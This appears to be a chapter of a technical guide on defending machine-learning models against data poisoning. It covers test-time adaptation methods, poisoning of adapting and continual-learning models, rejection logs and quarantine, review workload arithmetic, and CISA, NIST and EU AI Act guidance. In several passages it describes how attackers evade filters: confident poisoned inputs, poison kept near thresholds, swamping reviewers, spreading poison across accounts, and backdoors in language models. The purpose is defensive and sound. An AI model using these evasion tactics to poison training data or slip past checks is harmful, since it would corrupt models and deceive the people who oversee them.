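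*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, a method that combines a filter with a limit on weight changes. EATA skips images whose predictions have an entropy above $0.4 \ln C$ (about 2.8 for 1,000 classes) or closely resemble the average prediction for images it has already learned from. It also penalises changes to the weights that mattered most under the old conditions, much as elastic weight consolidation does.

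Tests of EATA used ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Under the heaviest random noise, an ordinary network misclassified 97.8% of the images. Tent reduced the error to 71.6% and EATA to 65.0%. Most of EATA's additional improvement came from skipping uncertain images. When the methods adapted to one corruption after another without a reset, Tent's accuracy fell to zero on both corrupted and clean images, while EATA's weight penalty preserved nearly all its accuracy on clean ones.

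The entropy threshold has to suit the data. When Niu and colleagues made it stricter, EATA discarded so many images that it couldn't learn the new conditions, as with the sensor filter. A looser threshold let in images with misleading gradients.

A year later, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that EATA could itself collapse when label frequencies shift. They tested an extreme case by presenting the images one class at a time. The table gives the average accuracy over 15 types of corruption.

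| Network | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% | Not reported |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.3% | 49.9% | 58.0% |

Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values by their average and spread over the current batch, and both are misleading when the batch comes from a single class. Group and layer normalisation calculate the average and spread for each image separately, so they avoid this problem.

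SAR, the new method in the table, keeps EATA's entropy threshold but restrains the weights differently. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} E(x; \theta + \epsilon)$$

which is the highest entropy that any small change $\epsilon$ to the weights could produce. This steers the model towards weights where one bad update does little damage. If the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, a sign of collapse, SAR restores the original weights. On the vision transformer, the filter raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the new objective raised it to 54.5%, and the resets raised it to 58.2%.

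Niu and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient clipping. With a limit of 0.1, the model was hardly better than one that didn't adapt, and a limit of 1.0 didn't prevent collapse. Gradient sizes differ between models and types of corruption, so a limit chosen for one setting may not suit another.

*RDumb* (2023) retested EATA on continually changing corruptions and found that, with a vision transformer, it did worse than no adaptation. The paper also notes that EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet images to decide which weights to protect, so the protection relies on a fixed reference set from the old conditions. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties that also stop the network's internal features from collapsing.

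### Poisoning a model that adapts

EATA and SAR protect against inputs that confuse the model, but an attacker can look for inputs that make it confidently wrong. These inputs have low entropy, so they pass the filter, and EATA gives them extra weight.

Experimental results differ on how vulnerable test-time adaptation is to poisoning. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that a low share of poisoned inputs substantially degraded models using four adaptation methods, including Tent. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that such results overstate the risk. In its experiments, attackers who couldn't see other users' inputs had difficulty affecting the model's answers to those users, especially when the model used CoTTA or ROID, two methods that keep a slowly moving average of the model's weights.

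Poisoning can also affect models that learn a sequence of tasks with labels. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most outlier filters assume only a small share of the data is poisoned. An attacker who controls one task may poison all of its data, leaving no clean majority to compare samples with.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied how far limits on weight changes can help. In their model, the learner fits each new task with a penalty for moving away from its previous weights, and the defender may choose any penalty. The outcome depends on how often attacks occur and whether the planted changes average to zero.

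| Poisoned tasks | Planted changes | Can a defender guarantee that the model converges? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Push in a consistent direction | No |
| A constant share | Average out to zero, but with no limit on size | No |
| A constant share | Average out to zero and stay limited in size | Yes |
| A fixed number, however long learning lasts | Any | Yes, with an extra check |

The first row describes an attacker who imitates a distribution shift. Hu and Duan explain that the planted changes are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones, so a penalty strong enough to block them also blocks learning. The theorem shows that in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee safety, but it doesn't imply that every such attack succeeds. It holds even when all the honest tasks come from the same distribution.

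Hu and Duan's extra check, in the last row, deals with a different ambiguity. A large weight update may mean that a poisoned task is damaging a good model, or that a clean task is repairing a damaged one. The check combines the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier tasks, and rejects the update if the remainder is too large.

### Evidence from outside the data

Changed conditions and an attack may produce identical data, so a defender needs other evidence to tell them apart. Suppose recorded house prices start to fall. If interest rates have risen, the lower prices should come from many estate agents and affect most streets, and the land registry should confirm them. If someone has planted false sales to lower estimates for one street, those sales may come from one account, affect only that street and be missing from the registry.

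The source of the data is the easiest of these signals to check, but legitimate changes can also start in one place. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that use different scanners, and proposes removing any participant whose data drift, whether or not the cause is malicious. This protects the shared model, but if one hospital buys a new scanner before the others, the model loses its first examples from that scanner. An attacker with many accounts can also make an attack look like a general trend. In Kloft and Laskov's formula, the protection depends on the attacker's total share, so it matters that each account belongs to a different person.

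The breadth of a change is a similarly imperfect guide to its cause. A new motorway can lower prices on a single street, and an indiscriminate attack can affect the whole town. Asking whom the change benefits may be more informative. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), an attacker's changes depend on the deployed classifier, because the attacker is trying to get past it, whereas most drift detectors treat drift as unrelated to the classifier. A change concentrated where the model is easiest to fool is therefore more suspicious than one spread evenly.

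New labels from a trusted source are the strongest evidence, because they show directly whether the recorded answers are still right. They would settle the newsletter case, where the inputs look the same and only the staff's wishes have changed. But they cost money and can arrive late. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can exhaust the labelling budget with examples that look new and informative, even if the experts recognise every one as fake.

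Random checks also easily miss rare poison. If 1% of the new data is poisoned, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned example. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, the chance is about 2.5%. Poison with correct labels passes even when an expert checks it. For example, if someone really sells a house to a friend at a low price, the land registry entry is true, but the estimates for that street still fall.

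## Rejected examples: logging, review and reinstatement

Outside evidence about an example often arrives after a filter has rejected it. For instance, a land registry entry may confirm that an unusual sale was real, but the developer can't restore the record if they have deleted it and kept no log. A rejection log lets developers recover valid examples, correct a faulty rule or trace an attack to its source.

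### What a log entry contains

A log entry should contain enough information for someone else to repeat the decision. The table shows the entry for a mansion whose recorded sale price of $2 million was correct, in a town where house prices averaged $300,000 with a standard deviation of $60,000.

| Field | Entry for the mansion | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Example or its hash | Copy in quarantine, plus a hash | Read the record, or recognise it if it returns |
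| Source | One estate agent's account | Find other records from the same contributor |
| Time | 3 March, 09:12 | Find records that arrived together |
| Rule | Distance from the average price | See which rules reject the most valid records |
| Score | 28.3 standard deviations | Rank the rejected records |
| Threshold | 3 standard deviations | See how close the decision was |
| Detector version | Filter 2.1, compared with last year's sales | Repeat the calculation |
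| Reviewer | A named member of staff | Compare reviewers with one another |
| Decision | Reinstated, because the land registry confirms the sale | Correct the rule |

The detector version should include the reference set, because the same sale would score differently against next year's prices.

A log that stores only hashes of rejected examples supports neither review nor a search for near-copies. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Nobody can read an example from its hash, and although the same file always gives the same hash, an attacker can get a different one by moving a comma. The NSA and its partners recommend hashes for datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content, because a hash can show whether the content has changed. Some of these addresses lapse, and whoever buys them can replace what the list points to. For one image dataset, buying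 enough of them for an effective attack could cost as little as $60.

Anyone who can edit the rejection log can hide an attack. The NSA and its partners recommend recording changes to the data in an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger, so that no single party can alter it unnoticed. In a rejection log of this kind, a reviewer who changes a decision adds a new signed entry and leaves the old one in place.

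### Deletion and quarantine

A rejected example can't be recovered once it is deleted. Quarantine instead moves it to a separate store that the training program can't read, where it stays until somebody reinstates or deletes it. If a developer had quarantined the valid sensor readings that the filter rejected after the true mean moved, the developer could reinstate them once a technician confirmed the change and immediately use them as a new reference set.

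Quarantined examples need a review deadline and a default outcome for any not reviewed in time. If unreviewed examples return to the training data automatically, an attacker can submit thousands of strange but harmless examples to keep reviewers busy until the poisoned ones are released. Deleting unreviewed examples prevents this, but it also discards any valid ones that nobody had time to check.

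Sometimes it is more important to correct the rule than the individual decision. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018) describes the open-source version of Google's data-validation system. The system reports where new data break the schema, and developers then either fix the data or, if the data have changed for a good reason, update the schema. For example, if a town begins to register houseboats as a separate property type, adding that type to the schema clears every record that the filter rejected because the type was missing.

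### Refused weight updates

The log entry for a refused weight update should record the training step, the examples in the batch, the affected weights, the size of the update, the limit and what the program did. For the batch with the mistyped 80, the log would show an average gradient 9.6 times the cap of 15 and individual gradients of 0, 0, 0 and −576, the last of which identifies the faulty example. Computing individual gradients at every step takes a lot of computation, but a program can do it only for refused batches if it has saved the weights from those steps.

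If updates to safety-critical weights are limited, the log should also record the method used to select those weights and their total distance from the trusted checkpoint. A series of updates that push the same layer in the same direction deserves more attention than scattered updates of the same size. Such a series could come from coordinated poisoning or from a harmless task that needs those weights.

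A developer can't reinstate an old update, because the program computed it for weights that have since changed. The developer can retry the batch, as the Ling team did in its training runs, and use the log to help find the cause of the rejection. If one example appears in three rejected batches that otherwise have nothing in common, it is the likely cause. If the batch causes no trouble the second time, the hardware or the state of the model is a more likely explanation.

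Clipping usually happens too often to log each instance. Summaries for each class or source, such as the share of gradients that exceeded the limit and by how much, would be enough to show that clipping is holding back a small group, as it did the 8s in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment. In federated learning, the server can log only participants and their updates.

### The arithmetic of review

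Suppose a million examples include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has a detection rate of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%, the averages that Li and colleagues report for TraceGuard on much more heavily poisoned data. It flags 246 poisoned examples and about 54,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in 200 of the flagged examples is poisoned. In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the poisoned share of the data, the poisoned share of the flagged examples is

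$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When poison is this rare, the review workload depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The table uses a fixed detection rate of 98.4% and a review time of 30 seconds per example.

| False positive rate | Flagged examples | Poisoned share of them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 54,200 | 1 in 220 | 450 hours |
| 1% | 10,200 | 1 in 42 | 85 hours |
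| 0.1% | 1,250 | 1 in 5 | 10 hours |
| 0.025% | 500 | 1 in 2 | 4 hours |

The filter has already removed the poison, so reviewers read the rejected examples only to recover clean ones and learn about the attack. They can do much of both with less work than reading all 54,200.

Grouping by source helps most when an attacker uses few accounts. Suppose the million examples come from 20,000 accounts with 50 each, and all the poison comes from five of them. The filter flags about 49 of the 50 examples in each of those accounts, but only two or three in a typical honest one. Reviewers who start with the accounts that have the highest flagged share will find the attacker almost at once, though they may also find an honest account with unusual examples, such as a houseboat dealer's. If the attacker instead spreads the poison over 250 accounts, each has between three and four flagged examples on average,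 and grouping helps very little.

Ranking rejected examples by anomaly score puts the most unusual ones first. If 123 of the 246 poisoned examples were among the 1,000 highest scores, reviewers would find them in about eight hours. An attacker who knows how examples are scored will try to keep the poisoned ones close to the threshold, so any that are rejected will be near the bottom of the list.

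Random sampling is better for judging the filter itself. If reviewers read 400 random rejections by one rule and find 320 valid, about 80% of everything the rule rejects is valid, give or take four percentage points. The review takes a little over three hours, and the result may be reason enough to change the rule. Sampling each rule and each group separately also shows whether a filter rejects valid examples from one group more often than from others.

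### How well review works in practice

Reviewers do much better when errors are common and visible. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), people checked examples that an algorithm had flagged as mislabelled and confirmed about half. Wrong labels are far more common than poison in most datasets, and a person can usually see that a photograph of a cat doesn't show a dog, but there is no such clue when a poisoned example has a correct label.

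NIST describes a case in which real attackers targeted a deployed detector of fraudulent web pages, not its training data. Pages that the detector classified with low confidence went to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these pages, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

Language models could do some of the reading, but when Zhang and colleagues tried six of them on documents from Poison Fountain, the models' classifications of documents as defective often differed from people's. Language models might still help to sort the queue, as long as their approval alone isn't enough to reinstate an example.

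False alarms also affect whether anyone reads the log. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) studied a large technology company that constantly retrains its models on new data. Its engineers had abandoned an earlier validation tool after having to tune the alert thresholds by hand. The paper also cites Lwakatare and colleagues (2021), who found that most engineering teams ignore such alerts. A false alarm at the company Shankar and colleagues studied also blocks retraining, so the model in use goes out of date.

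Their system, GATE, checks each day's data as a whole by comparing a statistical summary of it with those of individual earlier days, so an ordinary Saturday resembles other Saturdays even if it differs from Friday. It also groups features that tend to change together, so that one fault doesn't set off hundreds of alarms, and ranks the groups for the engineers. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days, and most of the features looked abnormal in some way. Many features in the top-ranked group concerned audio, which pointed the engineers to an audio bug.

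Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two datasets, each with a month of data. At a threshold that caught 90% of the bad days, its precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. This supports grouping and ranking, but the task was much easier than finding poison because between 17% and 59% of the days were bad, depending on the dataset and the definition. In the example with 250 poisoned documents, the same improvement would raise the poisoned share of the flagged examples only from one in 220 to about one in 105.

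### What the log leaves out

A rejection log contains only what the filter caught. If the filter in the example detected only 5% of the poisoned examples, close to the rate Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter achieved against their own poison, the log would still hold about 54,000 entries and look much the same, but about 237 poisoned examples would be in the training data.

Reviewers therefore have to sample the accepted data too, though this can't rule out a small attack. If they read 3,000 accepted examples and find no poison, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the accepted data is poisoned. In 946,000 accepted examples, there could still be up to about 950 poisoned ones, nearly four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. This estimate also assumes that the reviewers recognise poison when they read it.

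Developers can also measure the detection rate directly by adding examples of known attacks to a copy of the data and counting how many the filter removes. This test doesn't show whether the filter would catch attacks that nobody has thought of.

Recording the source of accepted examples as well as rejected ones is useful after an attack succeeds. NIST describes poison forensics, which starts from misbehaviour in a deployed model and traces it back to the responsible training examples. Once developers have found one of these examples, they can use the record to look up everything else from the same source.

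### Putting poison back

Reviewers can mistakenly reinstate poisoned examples that the filter caught. Suppose they read all 54,200 flagged examples and recognise 90% of the poisoned ones. They reinstate the other 25, so the training data contain 29 poisoned examples, including the four that the filter missed. If they recognise only half, the total rises to 127, which might be enough for a backdoor like those of Souly and colleagues.

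The NSA and its partners warn that some edits, such as an invisible watermark in an image, look valid to human reviewers but still affect a model, so an example's normal appearance is weak evidence for reinstating it. Confirmation from an independent source is stronger evidence, and requiring a second person to agree also helps. When many of the examples being considered for reinstatement come from one contributor, the developer can first train a small test model on them together with the clean data they would join, as with any suspicious batch.

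Deleting a reinstated example that later turns out to be poisoned doesn't remove its effect on the weights. NIST describes two remedies from research on removing the influence of particular records, known as machine unlearning. The developer can retrain the model, either from scratch or from a checkpoint, or adjust the weights, which removes the influence only approximately. The log should therefore record when each reinstated example first entered training, so that the developer knows which checkpoints predate its use.

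### Privacy and secrecy

Unusual records are often the easiest to connect to a person. A town may have only one $2 million mansion, and a hospital only one patient with a certain implant, so a quarantine store of rejected records can be more sensitive than the dataset they came from. A plain hash gives little protection to a short value such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Differential privacy may ensure that almost nothing about a patient can be learned from the model, but it doesn't cover the log, which can contain the exact length of that patient's gradient.

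An append-only log conflicts with the need to delete personal data. One solution is to refer to each quarantined example in the log only by a random identifier, and to encrypt the example itself with its own key. When the retention period ends, the developer destroys the key, which makes the example unreadable but keeps the record of the decision.

The log also needs protection from attackers, because the rules, scores and thresholds in it would show them how to get past the filter. Operators can tell a contributor that a record was rejected without revealing its score.

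### What official guidance recommends

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the joint guidance on AI data security on 22 May 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advice, and its main recommendations on rejected data are these:

- Use anomaly detection to find and remove suspicious data before training.
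- Clean the data regularly, especially before every training or fine-tuning run.
- Do not store suspicious data found while checking a dataset before taking it in.
- If listed web content has changed, remove it from the list or flag it for further review.
- If the training database fails its certificate check, stop the run and audit the whole database.

A strict reading of the third recommendation rules out quarantine, but the fourth calls for human review of suspicious content. Quarantining that content outside the training database serves the apparent purpose of both, though this isn't explicit in the guidance.

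Two other pieces of the guidance's advice fit the evidence poorly. It treats slow change as a likely sign of ordinary drift and abrupt change as a likely sign of an attack, so a reviewer who relied on it would probably clear a slowly growing Boiling Frog attack. It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, and it strengthened the poison in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. The guidance is more cautious about filtering web-scale data, which it calls a "best-effort endeavor", and says developers of foundation models should ideally provide test results for their filters.

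To reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, NIST's March 2025 taxonomy suggests access controls, data sanitisation and validation, and records of where a dataset came from and whether anyone has altered it. It calls such poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and notes that sanitisation works less well against stealthy attacks than against those that control a large share of the data. For web data, it recommends checking downloads against published hashes, but warns that finding poison in a large training set may be very difficult.

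### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's purpose. It also requires training data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, so a provider has to consider both the poisoned samples that a filter misses and the rare valid ones that it removes. The required technical documentation includes a description of data-cleaning methods, such as outlier detection. The Act doesn't specify a rejection log, but keeping one would be an obvious way to support that description.

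Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as data poisoning. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, a summary without legal force, adds that systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults.

Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply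 are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the amendment, a system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

Checking whether a filter rejects more valid examples from some groups than from others may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a, which already applies, allows providers and deployers to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
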